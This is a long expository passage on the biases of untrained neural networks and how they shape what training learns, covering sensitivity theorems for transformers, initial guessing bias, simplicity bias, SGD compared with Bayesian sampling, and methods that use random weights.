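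B measures how strongly layer normalisation can amplify small differences. Normalisation divides the signals at each position by their standard deviation. If the signals are almost equal, it divides by a number close to zero, and a tiny difference becomes a large one. To prevent this, engineers add a small constant ε to the variance, the square of the standard deviation. With L layers, B is then at most (1 + 1/√ε)ᴸ, so for long enough inputs no single bit can change the answer. The transformer gives every input of that length the same answer, whatever its weights. (The proof requires outputs to clear a fixed margin on either side of zero.)

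The required input length can be impractically long, though. With the common value ε = 10⁻⁵ and 12 layers, the limit on B is about 10³⁰, so the formula guarantees a small change only for inputs of around 10⁶⁰ bits.

The main theorem covers the harder case of ε = 0, where B has no upper limit. Amplification is huge only when all D signals at some position are nearly equal. This requires D − 1 differences to be close to zero at once, and the volume of weights that achieve this shrinks as the (D − 1)th power of the allowed difference. For any particular input, random weights therefore almost always keep B small enough for the factor 1/N to outweigh it.

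Kövér and colleagues then add up the chances of failure over all input lengths. If D is large compared with L, the total is finite, and a standard theorem says that with probability 1 only finitely many lengths fail. So for all sufficiently long inputs, almost every transformer has at least

N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

inputs with a sensitivity of zero. PARITY and FIRST have none, so almost no setting of the weights computes them at every length.

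This bias does not simply reflect how common insensitive functions are. If a coin flip decides a function's output on each input, there is only about a 63% chance that at least one input has zero sensitivity. Kövér and colleagues also tested random transformers with two to six layers on strings of 100 bits. With all four ways of drawing the weights, the great majority of strings had a sensitivity at or near zero.

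### What the theorem leaves open

Zero volume does not make a function impossible to learn in practice. Kövér and colleagues trained 50 transformers on each function, again with 100 bits:

| Function | Average sensitivity at 100 bits | Inputs with zero sensitivity | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | 100 | none | not learned |
| FIRST | 1 | none | learned perfectly |
| MAJORITY | about 8 | about 84% | learned perfectly |

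FIRST poses no problem at this length because the theorem is about all lengths at once. At any one length, a transformer that computes FIRST with some margin still does so after a tiny change to its weights, so the function has a positive volume. The theorem doesn't give the input length at which the problem starts. For a network with 12 layers and 768 signals per position, it guarantees roughly N²⁷ insensitive inputs. That is more than the total number of inputs until N reaches 208, so the guarantee cannot hold for shorter inputs.

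Kövér and colleagues call functions like FIRST "provably unlearnable" for long enough inputs, but they prove only that random draws of weights miss such functions. Training is not a random draw, and it can reach precisely arranged weights, as the photograph experiment showed. To extend the result to training, they rely on other work that links generalisation to the volume of weights that fit the target. The failure on PARITY is consistent with this extension, but the success on FIRST shows that the theorem alone is not enough to predict what a transformer will learn at ordinary input lengths.

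There is no proof of whether MAJORITY has positive volume, only the successful training runs and a conjecture that it does. The theorem does not exclude MAJORITY, because the function has exponentially many insensitive inputs. But one step of the proof seems to count against the conjecture, because it applies to any input chosen in advance, including one with equally many zeros and ones, where a single flip has to change the majority. If D is large enough compared with L, almost every transformer would then get long tied inputs wrong. MAJORITY may well have a large volume at the lengths people use but none over all lengths.

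### A head start for one answer

Random networks can also be biased toward particular answers. In *Initial Guessing Bias*, Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2024) tested untrained convolutional networks on photographs of cats and dogs. With tanh units and average pooling, which replaces a group of neighbouring signals by their mean, the networks usually classified about half the pictures as dogs. With ReLU and max pooling, which keeps only the largest signal in each group, most networks put nearly all the pictures in one class, which is the lopsidedness described in the previous section.

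A ReLU unit never gives a negative output, so its average output over many pictures is above zero. That average, multiplied by the weight of the unit's connection to "dog", adds the same amount to the dog score of every picture. The connection to "cat" has a different random weight, so it adds a different amount to the cat score. Summed over all the units, these amounts favor one class regardless of the picture. A tanh unit is negative as often as positive, so its average is zero and it doesn't create this bias.

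Francazi and colleagues proved that, for a very wide network with one hidden layer and random data centred on zero, the bias appears exactly when the average output of the hidden units is not zero. Max pooling raises that average, and so can inputs not centred on zero, such as pixel values between 0 and 1. Extra layers amplify an existing bias but cannot create one. Subtracting a suitable constant from each ReLU output removes the bias.

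Almost every random network favours either dogs or cats before training, but which one depends on its initial weights. Across many draws, networks favour each class equally often, so the ensemble as a whole favours neither.

Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, found the same kind of bias in untrained language models. They fed the models random sequences of tokens and recorded the most probable next token. In a small GPT-2-style model, a single token accounted for 2.6% to 6.75% of all predictions, depending on the length of the sequences and the random seed, the number that determines the random weights. In a larger model with 1.2 billion weights, the share was 3.95% to 10.2%. The vocabulary had about 50,000 tokens, so an even spread would give each token 0.002%. The larger model's most common prediction was always token 23,062 with one seed and always token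 20,694 with another.

Li and colleagues traced this to the same asymmetry in the activation function. They measured how similar the signals from unrelated inputs become, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means pointing in the same direction. After one ReLU layer the expected similarity is 1/π, or about 0.32, and it approaches 1 as layers are added. With tanh it stays at 0. Attention alone has almost no effect, but it greatly amplifies a similarity that is already there, because averaging over many positions cancels what is particular to each token and keeps what they share. In a simplified model, one ReLU layer followed by averaging over T positions gives a similarity of

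T / (T + π − 1),

which is 0.98 for 128 positions. A second ReLU layer in place of the averaging gives only 0.49. The shared direction then largely determines the favourite. In 76 of 100 random models, the most common prediction was the token that best matched it.

Layer normalisation, which limits complexity, makes this bias worse. Close to zero, GELU is nearly linear and treats positive and negative signals alike. Normalisation spreads the signals over a wider range, where GELU is asymmetric. The repetitive sequences from untrained GPT-2 may partly have the same cause, since a model that favours a few tokens will tend to repeat them.

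Li and colleagues' own figures for LLaMA-style models (LLaMA is a family of language models from Meta) hardly support their claim that the preference is robust across designs. The most common token made up only 0.06% to 0.09% of predictions. With 10,000 predictions, the most common token would reach about 0.04% or 0.05% by chance. The top token also changed with every sequence length, even with the same seed, so these models did not consistently favour any one token.

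A likely reason is that LLaMA models normally use gated units, which multiply one signal by another. If the second signal is negative as often as positive and unrelated to the first, the products average about zero. Under Francazi and colleagues' criterion, this should leave little or no head start.

### What the head start does to training

A head start limits accuracy until training removes it. For N equally common classes, if a network assigns a share G of all examples to its favourite class, then

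accuracy ≤ 1 − (G − 1/N).

If half of the pictures show dogs but a network labels 90% of them as dogs, it can be right at most 60% of the time. Francazi and colleagues varied the strength of the bias by shifting the input data, without changing the network's design. The stronger the initial bias, the longer training took to remove it and the later accuracy improved. They suggest that the bias could be useful when one class is more common, but that would require steering it toward that class.

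How quickly training removes the bias also depends on other design choices. According to *Where You Place the Norm Matters* (2025), the bias can disappear early in training in some networks without normalisation layers. Batch normalisation, which rescales signals using averages over a group of examples, disrupts this favourable early loss of bias.

The loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, also affects whether the bias is unhelpful. In *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025) examined two loss functions meant to tolerate wrongly labelled examples. Both can fail to guide training when the network starts with a strong bias. A plausible reason is that these functions give little weight to labels to which the network assigns very low probability, and an untrained network with this bias assigns very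 low probability to most classes.

### When the bias does not fit the task

An untrained network's preference for dogs or for token 23,062 is arbitrary, because it is unrelated to the data. Simplicity bias, by contrast, has the same direction for every random draw of the weights. It helps whenever the function to be learned is simple in the same sense, and can hurt when the function is not.

Modular arithmetic, which uses only the remainder after division, is an example. A clock does this when 10 o'clock plus 5 hours gives 3 o'clock. Teney and colleagues (2024) gave networks a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15 and asked whether their sum, divided by M, leaves a remainder of at most M/2. As the sum rises, the answer changes twice every M steps, so the function changes more rapidly when M is smaller. They used M = 10, 7 and 4.

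A ReLU network solved only the version with M = 10. On the other two, it learned the training examples perfectly but failed on new ones. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three, but only after Teney and colleagues tuned a factor that multiplies the input of every unit. The best factor was larger for the harder versions, as one would expect if the network's typical complexity has to match the task. Some activation functions failed whatever the factor, so matching the complexity is not enough.

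A bias toward simplicity can also lead a network to rely on the wrong feature. In another experiment, Teney and colleagues placed a uniform grey band next to pictures of handwritten digits. The networks had to identify the digit, but the brightness of the band matched the digit's value in 97% of the training examples. Networks biased toward low complexity relied on the band, which is much easier to use than the shape of the digit. They did poorly when the band's brightness became random, a failure researchers call shortcut learning. Accuracy on the digits was highest for networks of medium complexity and lower for more complex ones.

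In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) learned the activation function from data to find out how often ReLU's bias is the wrong one. They represented the function as about 50 points joined by straight lines, so it could take almost any shape. An inner loop trained a network with the current shape, and an outer loop adjusted the shape to improve performance on held-out examples. Each round started from new random weights so that the shape would work for more than one network.

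On four standard image datasets, the learned activation functions barely improved on ReLU. The search ended close to GELU when it started from ReLU, while starting from a flat line led to wave-like functions that did about equally well. Researchers had apparently already found nearly the best choice for these images by trial and error. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) nevertheless examines different types of image task separately, instead of assuming that the bias helps with all of them.

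The results changed when Teney and colleagues (2025) kept the same images but asked for the answer as a number on a scale instead of a choice among ten categories. The learned activation functions were now clearly better than ReLU, and they produced more complex functions. More complex networks were also more accurate on this version of the task, but not on the version with categories. The right amount of simplicity therefore depends on the form of the answer, even when the images are the same.

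Neural networks also tend to do poorly on tables of data, such as customer records. A small change in one column, say from Friday to Saturday, can change the right answer abruptly, whereas similar photographs usually have the same label. On 16 such datasets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, which split the data by a series of simple questions. Networks with learned activation functions did as well as the trees. The best level of complexity varied between datasets, and ReLU did quite well on those where a simple function was best.

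Learned activation functions could also eliminate "grokking", in which a network fits its training examples early but generalises only much later. Teney and colleagues take this as evidence that grokking comes from a mismatch between the network and the data.

Transformers show the same pattern. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the fixed nonlinear functions in small transformers with learned ones, then froze those functions and retrained each network from scratch. The altered transformers learned two to three times as fast as standard ones on four-digit addition and on nested arithmetic with remainders. On the arithmetic with remainders, the standard transformer fitted its training data but still made mistakes on new problems, while the altered one made none.

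The gains were small for language. On a collection of children's stories, the altered transformers predicted the next token correctly more often at 11 of 12 network sizes, usually by less than one percentage point. The gains were somewhat larger for computer code than for ordinary text. Teney and colleagues (2026) point out that their networks are tiny by current standards and that the differences may vanish with more data.

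Activation functions learned for one arithmetic or copying task seldom helped with another unless the two were closely related, and many of the altered transformers did worse than the standard one on tasks they weren't designed for. Activation functions learned for language worked about equally well across English and code. Nobody has yet shown whether a single design could suit both language and arithmetic, since each of these searches optimised for one task at a time.

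## Does the bias before training explain what trained networks learn?

A large network can usually fit its training examples in an enormous number of ways, most of which are useless on new inputs. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2016 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues gave CIFAR10 photographs random labels. Gradient descent still fitted every label, with only moderately more computation than the correct labels required. A network that can do this could also memorise the correct labels without learning anything general, but networks trained on correct labels normally do well on new photographs.

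A strong form of the volume hypothesis from the first section is that, among the functions f that fit the data, training reaches each one with probability roughly proportional to P(f). If this is true, the untrained network's bias largely determines how well the trained network generalises.

### From the prior to the posterior

Guess-and-check accepts a random network only if it gets every example in a training set S right. The probability that the accepted network computes the function f is the posterior, P(f|S). Bayes' rule gives

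P(f|S) = P(S|f) · P(f) / P(S).

P(S|f) is the probability that f produces all the labels in S. A given function either does or doesn't, so this is 1 or 0. P(S) is the probability that a random network fits S, which is the sum of P(f) over all the functions that fit. Therefore

P(f|S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits S, and 0 otherwise.

Conditioning on the training data divides the probability of every function that fits them by the same number, so if one of these functions was a thousand times as probable as another beforehand, it still is.

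The two-input unit from the first section shows this on a small scale. Suppose the only training example maps input 10 to output 1. Three of the six functions fit it, namely OR (probability 1/4), copy x₁ (1/8), and "x₁ and not x₂" (1/8). These add up to P(S) = 1/2, so their posterior probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. On the unseen input 11, OR and copy x₁ both output 1, so the unit outputs 1 with probability 3/4. A learner that weights all sixteen possible functions equally would output 1 with probability 1/2. The difference comes entirely from the prior, and it helps only if 1 is the right answer.

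More data changes the balance. If f is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs and we draw m examples independently, f fits them all with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. Averaged over training sets, the posterior is then roughly proportional to

P(f) · (1 − ε)ᵐ.

The network's design affects only the first factor, and the data affect only the second. With 64 examples, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has about a 0.1% chance of fitting them all, and one that is wrong on half of inputs has a chance of 5 × 10⁻²⁰. If the correct function starts out a million times less probable than a rival that is wrong on 10% of inputs, it overtakes the rival after about 131 examples.

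All this is exact for guess-and-check, except for the averaging. Gradient descent doesn't draw networks at random, so experiments are needed to test whether its results follow the same formula.

### Weakening the bias on purpose

Early evidence that the bias before training explains what trained networks learn was only correlational. Random ReLU networks favour simple functions and trained ones generalise, but a third property of the networks could explain both. Mingard and colleagues (2025) note that this is hard to test in ReLU networks, because their bias hardly changes with the weight distribution. They used tanh networks instead, where a wider weight distribution makes complex functions more common.

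Deep tanh networks with weights drawn from a wide distribution are in the chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) worked out in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* that, in an infinitely wide and deep network, the outputs for different inputs become independent coin flips as the weights grow ever larger. Every function is then equally likely, so the network has no bias toward any of them.

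The experiment used networks with seven yes/no inputs and ten layers of 40 tanh units. The weights came from a bell curve with a width parameter of either 1 or 8. A value of 1 gives nearly the same prior as ReLU, while 8 gives the network from the first section that mostly computes complex functions.

Mingard and colleagues chose target functions ranging from simple to complex and trained a network 1,000 times on each. Every run started from new random weights and a new random choice of 64 of the 128 inputs for training. They trained the network until it got all 64 right, then tested it on the other 64.

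On simple targets, networks with wide weights made far more errors than those with narrow weights. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and on very complex targets both kinds did poorly. The learner from the first section, which has no preferences, stayed at chance level.

With narrow weights, the function that training produced most often was typically simpler than the target, while with wide weights it was typically more complex. Across 10,000 runs of a variant with 100 training examples, the networks with wide weights found no solution with a complexity below about 70, and those with narrow weights found none above it.

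Results on images were similar. On 1,000 MNIST digits and 5,000 CIFAR10 photographs, fully connected tanh networks generalised worse with a wider distribution of initial weights or with more layers. Randomising a quarter or half of the MNIST training labels, which makes the target more complex, reduced the advantage of a narrow distribution.

This is good evidence that the initial distribution matters, but widening the weights changes both P(f) and where gradient descent starts. A network that starts at a complex function may fit all its examples before it gets near a simple one. In a smaller version of the experiment, with five inputs, networks with wide weights started at complex functions and never reached simple ones during training. So a difference in test error does not by itself show that training picks functions in proportion to P(f).

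A second test comes closer to establishing that the bias before training explains what trained networks learn, because it predicts the outcome of training without using gradient descent. Mingard and colleagues grouped functions by complexity. They multiplied the share of random networks at each level of complexity by (1 − ε)ᵐ, averaged over the five functions at that level that were closest to the target. The result closely matched the range of complexities that training produced, for both network widths and for several sizes of training set. Using one or fifty functions instead of five changed little. The method is crude and justified mainly by its accuracy, but that accuracy would be surprising if the optimiser largely determined which functions the networks learned.

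The experiments also indicate that trained networks can fail to generalise well on a simple function if its P(f) is low. Mingard and colleagues (2023) compared two simple targets, using five inputs and 16 training examples. The first target, 0011 repeated eight times, copies a single input. The second, 1001 repeated eight times, is 1 when two particular inputs agree. Trained networks learned the first but did not generalise well on the second, which never appeared in 100 million random draws. They did worse than chance on parity, the highly sensitive function from the previous section.

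More data overcame this. With seven inputs, networks trained on 100 of the 128 possible examples generalised well on both parity and the repeated 1001. This roughly matches the formula, in which a large enough m can make up for a low P(f).

### Comparing training with sampling, one function at a time

Matching complexities is a fairly coarse test, since many functions share the same complexity. Mingard and colleagues (2020) compared the probabilities of individual functions. They used networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units to classify MNIST digits as odd or even, with 10,000 training images and 100 test images. As in the image experiments in the second section, a "function" here is a list of labels, one for each of the 100 test images. There are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) such lists, and a network of this kind can produce any of them while still fitting the training data.

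They trained a million networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a small batch of examples at each step. Guess-and-check would take far too long on a training set of this size, so they instead drew a million samples from the corresponding Gaussian process, which describes an infinitely wide random network.

| | Gaussian process | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Average error on the test images | 1.61% | 1.88% |
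| Share of results made up of the 913 lists that both methods found | 99.96% | 97.70% |

The same few tens of lists accounted for 90% of the results under both methods. The two methods' probabilities for each of these lists typically agreed to within a factor of ten, whereas the average probability across all lists is 10⁻³⁰. The favoured lists were also accurate, although lists with three errors or fewer make up only about one in 10²⁵ of all lists.

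Other optimisers gave similar results, as did convolutional networks on pictures of clothing and a text-reading network on film reviews. The match was imperfect on a small dataset of ionosphere measurements, where the trained networks had an error of 4.59% and the Gaussian process 5.41%.

The comparison is somewhat indirect because the Gaussian process had to produce outputs close to +1 or −1 on the training images, while guess-and-check requires only the correct sign. When Mingard and colleagues approximated the version that uses only signs, the probabilities still correlated strongly but matched less closely. They suspect that the approximation caused the looser match.

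The 913 lists also don't provide 913 separate confirmations. Mingard and colleagues found that some test images were much harder than others, and that errors on different images were nearly independent. One can therefore estimate the probability of a whole list by multiplying the probabilities for its images. Much of the agreement may arise because both methods misclassify the same few badly written digits.

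A similar error rate does not guarantee such close agreement. The neural tangent kernel is a theoretical model of gradient descent with infinitely small steps in an infinitely wide network. Its error was 1.69%, between those of the other two methods, but the lists it found covered only 65.8% of the SGD results. On this task, random sampling matched SGD better than the kernel did.

### Finding networks by guessing

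When the training set is small, researchers can draw random networks until one fits the data, as Chiang and colleagues (2023) did in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*. According to *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025), these random networks generalised about as well as networks trained by gradient descent, and wider random networks generalised better.

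Peleg and Hein (2024) disputed this. Alexander and colleagues report that Peleg and Hein pointed to confounding factors in the earlier experiments and ran their own, in which guessing did worse than gradient descent. Widening the network helped gradient descent but not guessing. Adding layers hurt both, but Peleg and Hein treat this result with caution because deeper networks usually generalise better.

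The main point of disagreement is whether only gradient descent benefits from extra width. If so, the benefit must come from the optimiser, because gradient descent and plain guessing use the same architecture and data. Pakman and colleagues found that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks as the training data grow, which suggests that experiments on very small training sets could overstate it. But plain guessing is feasible only on very small training sets.

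Alexander and colleagues answered this question by proof for one task, which is to reconstruct a matrix (a table of numbers) from incomplete measurements, given that it has low rank. In the simplest case, rank one, every row is a multiple of every other row, so if the first row is 1, 2 and the second row starts with 3, the missing number must be 6. The "network" is a product of several weight matrices, and its width is the size of the matrices in between.

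They proved that as the width grows, guess-and-check gets worse until it is no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. This holds for activation functions that treat positive and negative inputs symmetrically, such as tanh and sine, and for networks with no activation function. With no activation function and two weight matrices, each entry of the product is a sum of many random terms, and with enough terms the entries become practically independent. Fitting the 1, the 2 and the 3 then doesn't help predict the fourth number. Gradient descent from small initial weights does find low-rank solutions, as many earlier proofs have shown, so here the optimiser adds a bias toward low rank that the random ensemble lacks.

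Depth has the opposite effect. Alexander and colleagues proved that in networks with no activation function and suitably rescaled weights, guess-and-check improves as layers are added, until it generalises perfectly. Multiplying many random matrices tends to produce a matrix that stretches everything along one direction, so it is close to rank one. Even in this simple model, then, whether networks need gradient descent depends on their shape.

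### Why a typical fitting network can generalise

A separate line of theory concerns when to expect a random network that fits the data to generalise. Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) studied networks whose weights can take only a limited set of values. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) describes the Buzaglo result and extends it to continuous weights. The main assumption is that some small network could explain the data.

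Suppose the small network has w units per layer and the large one has D layers of W units. In each layer of the large network, w units copy the small network. Each of these units has W incoming weights, and the weights from units outside the copy must be zero so that those units don't interfere. This fixes about wW weights per layer, or wWD in total. The other weights, about W²D of them, can take any value without affecting the output.

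If each weight has q possible values, a random draw gets the fixed ones right with a probability of about q^(−wWD). P(S), the chance that a random network fits the data, must be at least this large. Putting this into the guarantee for guess-and-check from the second section gives, for m training examples,

error ≲ wWD · ln q / m.

The number of examples needed therefore grows with wWD rather than W²D, which is roughly the number of weights in the large network. A small explanation takes up a large share of the volume because many large networks contain a copy of it.

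The argument fails for continuous weights, because a random weight is never exactly zero. Madhow and Wang showed that weights close enough to the right values also work. Small deviations can grow from layer to layer, so in general the limit gains a factor of d, the depth of the small network. For a small network of 3 layers with 5 units each, inside a large one of 10 layers with 1,000 units each, wdWD is 150,000, while the large network has about 9 million weights. (This ignores constants and logarithms, which can be substantial.)

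They also allowed for wrong labels, which the large network has to reproduce as well. If c of the m labels are wrong, the limit becomes roughly W(wD + c)d / m. The network can therefore still generalise well with some wrong labels, but the guarantee weakens quickly in wide networks. With 1,000 units per layer and 1% wrong labels, the limit exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

This need not conflict with the proof that guess-and-check fails as networks get wider, because Madhow and Wang's limit also grows with W. With a fixed amount of data, the limit guarantees nothing once the network is wide enough. The two results also concern different activation functions and different ways of scaling the weights. Guess-and-check can work when the data are plentiful relative to the width, and in at least one family of models it fails when they are not.

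### What gradient descent adds

Guess-and-check produces a finished network in one step, while gradient descent passes through a series of intermediate networks whose order is not arbitrary. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) trained networks on ordinary images and tested them on altered ones during training. In one test, they adjusted the pixels of images from one class so that the average brightness and colour at each position matched those of another class. A dog adjusted to match goldfish still looks like a dog, with slightly redder fur. Between roughly 16 and 4,096 training steps, the networks tended to assign such images to the class they had been adjusted to match, most strongly at around 512 steps.

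In another test, Belrose and colleagues generated artificial images that matched a real class only in their average pixel values and the correlations between pairs of pixels. To a person, the CIFAR10 versions look nothing like aeroplanes or frogs, but networks early in training assigned many of them to the class whose statistics they shared. The networks later lost this ability as they came to depend on more complex patterns. Language models at first behaved similarly on text generated from the frequencies of single tokens and pairs of tokens.

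The order of learning probably depends on both gradient descent and the random initial network. Belrose and colleagues write the network's error as a sum of terms, one for the averages of the inputs, one for their pairwise correlations, and so on. If the untrained network responds smoothly enough to its inputs, the later terms start out tiny, and gradient descent works on the larger ones first. The order matters most if training stops early, since the networks eventually moved on to the complicated patterns.

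Learned features are a clearer contribution of training. Training changes which inputs a real network's hidden layers represent as similar, and this lets the network reuse what it has learned on a new task. In an infinitely wide network of the standard kind, training leaves these similarities unchanged. The Gaussian process in the MNIST comparison cannot carry over learning to a new task in this way. The close match in that comparison shows that feature learning made little difference on MNIST, which is an easy task.

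Mingard and colleagues (2025) accept much of this. They use the prior to explain why large networks generalise at all, but not why some generalise better than others. As evidence for the prior's role, they point out that Gaussian processes and related methods generalise nearly as well as trained networks on standard datasets without using SGD. They think feature learning is probably important in explaining why some networks generalise better on large datasets, and they attribute much of the progress in systems like GPT-4 to biases that the optimiser introduces.

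This is a sensible division, but it limits what the prior can explain. The function-by-function comparisons come from small networks and mostly easy tasks, while most practical interest is in large networks and hard tasks. Optimiser settings unrelated to P(f) can also matter. Mingard and colleagues (2023) cite experiments in which small batches improved accuracy by up to 5% over large ones, although adjusting the learning rate or training for longer can make up the difference.

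### When the search fails

The posterior describes only networks that fit all their training data, and gradient descent does not always find such a network. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) studied this with a hidden version of parity. Each input is a string of d bits, and the label is the parity of a fixed half of them. The network has to learn which half.

With 20 bits there are 184,756 ways to choose half of them, so testing every choice against a few dozen examples would almost certainly identify the right one. Finding it by gradient descent is much harder, because a partly correct choice predicts no better than a completely wrong one, which leaves little signal for step-by-step improvement.

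Paren gave small transformers a fixed 10,000 training steps and found that more distinct examples could make them less accurate. This should not happen under the posterior formula, since extra correct examples can only count against wrong functions. But accuracy on the training examples was also low, so the transformers had not finished learning. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the number of examples, the drop in accuracy shrank but did not disappear.

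Ordinary layered networks, unlike transformers, improved steadily with more data. They handled complex parities better than transformers did, but noisy labels worse. Some of these differences may not be due to the architecture, because the transformers also had about 35 times as many weights, a different learning rate and extra measures against overfitting. The effect within transformers does not depend on this comparison, and it shows that a function can be easy to identify from the data but still hard to reach by training.

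### How much is left for training to do

The posterior also lets us measure how much selection is still needed. Discarding half of the random networks is one bit of selection, so keeping only those that fit S takes log₂(1/P(S)) bits. If the networks assigned one of two labels to each of 10,000 images by coin flip, this would be 10,000 bits.

For the convolutional network on MNIST in the second section, P(S) was very roughly 10⁻⁶²⁰, so selection had to supply about 2,060 bits. The bias of the random ensemble had in effect supplied the rest, nearly four-fifths of the information in the training labels. On CIFAR10, the harder task, P(S) was around 10⁻²⁸⁸⁰, so selection had to supply about 9,570 bits and the bias supplied only a small share. The share supplied before training thus depends heavily on the task.

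Even where the bias explains most of what trained networks learn, a search method is still needed to find networks that fit the data. Guess-and-check would need around 10⁶²⁰ draws to find one that fits MNIST. Mingard and colleagues (2020) used gradient descent to train a million networks on a similar task with the same number of images.

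## What can networks with random weights already do?

A network with random weights is rarely useful for a practical task on its own. In *Slot Machines* (Aladago and Torresani, 2021), such networks classified about 10% of MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, the same as guessing among ten categories. But researchers can get useful results by keeping most of a network random and fitting, choosing or rewiring the rest. How much they have to add gives an idea of how much the random part already provides.

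### Restoring a picture without seeing any others

The deep image prior is the method that needs the least data. In *Deep Image Prior*, Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017) restored each damaged photograph with a convolutional network, using no other images. The network turns a fixed block of random noise into an image. Its weights start out random, and gradient descent adjusts all of them, several million in total, until the image resembles the damaged photograph. The network is therefore "untrained" only in the sense that it has learned nothing from other images.

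For a noisy photograph x₀, gradient descent reduces

‖f(z) − x₀‖²,

where z is the block of noise and f(z) is the network's output. To enlarge a small photograph, Ulyanov and colleagues shrink f(z) before comparing it with x₀. To fill in missing pixels, they compare only the pixels that are present.

Copying a noisy photograph can clean it because the network reproduces natural-looking structure much sooner than noise. It eventually copies the noise too, but stopping early leaves most of it out. With one heavily compressed picture, the network had recovered most of the detail without the blocky artefacts after 2,400 steps, but by 50,000 steps the artefacts were back.

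The preference for natural-looking structure is visible even before any fitting. With random weights, the outputs contain patches and repeating patterns instead of static.

The table gives average scores, in decibels, for enlarging 14 standard test images. A score 10 decibels higher means one tenth of the squared error.

| Method | Learned from other images? | Enlarged 4 times | Enlarged 8 times |
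|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting the pixels directly | No | 24.93 | 22.56 |
| Bicubic interpolation, a standard formula | No | 26.05 | 23.09 |
| Deep image prior | No | 27.00 | 24.15 |
| LapSRN, a strong trained network of the time | Yes | 28.13 | 24.35 |

The deep image prior closed a little under half of the gap between the formula and the trained network at fourfold enlargement, and 84% of it at eightfold. The first row uses the same error measure without a network, so the deep image prior's improvement over that row comes from the network's structure.

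People choose that structure, and their choice matters a great deal. On a benchmark of realistic noise, Ulyanov and colleagues' usual design scored 41.95 decibels, while a standard design called ResNet scored 31.95, with about ten times the squared error. The bias also covers only local texture. Ulyanov and colleagues don't expect the method to fill in a large missing part of a face, because the network contains no information about faces.

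In *Deep Random Projector*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) came closer to using a purely random network. They froze the weights at their random values and adjusted the input noise instead, in a network with fewer layers. These changes made the method much faster. But they also added an explicit preference for smooth images to keep the quality up, so the frozen network probably didn't supply all of the useful bias.

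### Random filters with a trained readout

Another approach trains only the readout, a final layer that takes a weighted sum of the signals it receives. In 2009, Jarrett and colleagues used one layer of random convolutional filters and a trained readout to classify photographs of about a hundred kinds of object. They got 53% right. Training the filters as well raised this only to 54.2%.

In *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011) partly explained why random weights can produce useful features. In their networks, a pooling unit squares a filter's responses at neighbouring positions and adds them up. They proved that this unit responds most strongly to a wave at the filter's strongest frequency, wherever the wave's crests fall.

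Suppose a filter multiplies the strength of three frequencies by 3, 2 and 1. After squaring, the unit's response is 9 times the image's energy at the first frequency, plus 4 times its energy at the second, plus its energy at the third. If the total energy is fixed, the response is largest when all of it is at the first frequency. Shifting the image moves the waves but doesn't change their energy, so the response stays the same (exactly if the filter wraps around at the edges, and nearly so otherwise). Almost any random filter passes one frequency more strongly than the others, so the unit detects one kind of texture even when the image shifts slightly.

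To test this explanation, Saxe and colleagues used a different random filter at every position, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. Accuracy fell by 3.8 percentage points on photographs of toys and by 1.5 on greyscale CIFAR-10. The networks still did clearly better than a linear classifier on raw pixels, so random units must help in some other way too.

On greyscale CIFAR-10, a linear classifier on raw pixels got 28.2% right, the best random network 53.2% and the best trained network 59.5%. The random layer gave about four-fifths of the trained network's improvement over the linear classifier. This share has probably shrunk as training has improved. By 2021, Aladago and Torresani's conventionally trained comparison network scored 92.6% on the colour version.

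The best random network was picked from 11 designs, which is a form of selection. Many trained networks did worse than random networks with a better design. Designs that scored well with random weights usually scored well after training, so Saxe and colleagues could use random weights to compare designs about 30 times faster than by training them.

### Why random units help

XOR, which no weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ can compute, shows the other way that random units help. Suppose a linear readout receives x₁, x₂ and the output of one random unit like those in the first section. Half of the time, that unit always outputs 0 or copies an input, which adds nothing. The rest of the time it computes OR, "x₁ and not x₂" or "x₂ and not x₁", and any of these is enough. With OR, for example, the readout can compute 2·OR − x₁ − x₂:

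| x₁, x₂ | OR | 2·OR − x₁ − x₂ | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With ten random units, the chance that none of them helps is 1 in 1,024, so a large enough set of random units is likely to include a useful one without anyone having to design it.

Each new unit adds a dimension. The four XOR inputs are the corners of a square, and no straight line separates the corners labeled 0 from those labeled 1. A useful third coordinate lifts some corners out of the plane so that a flat surface can separate the two groups. Once there are as many linearly independent units as training examples, a linear readout can fit any set of labels.

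But suppose we train the readout only on 00, 01 and 10, with an OR unit available. Many sets of weights fit these three examples. The smallest weights that fit give x₁/3 + x₂/3 + 2·OR/3, which outputs 4/3 on the unseen input 11. This is closer to OR's value of 1 than to XOR's value of 0, even though the random unit made XOR possible.

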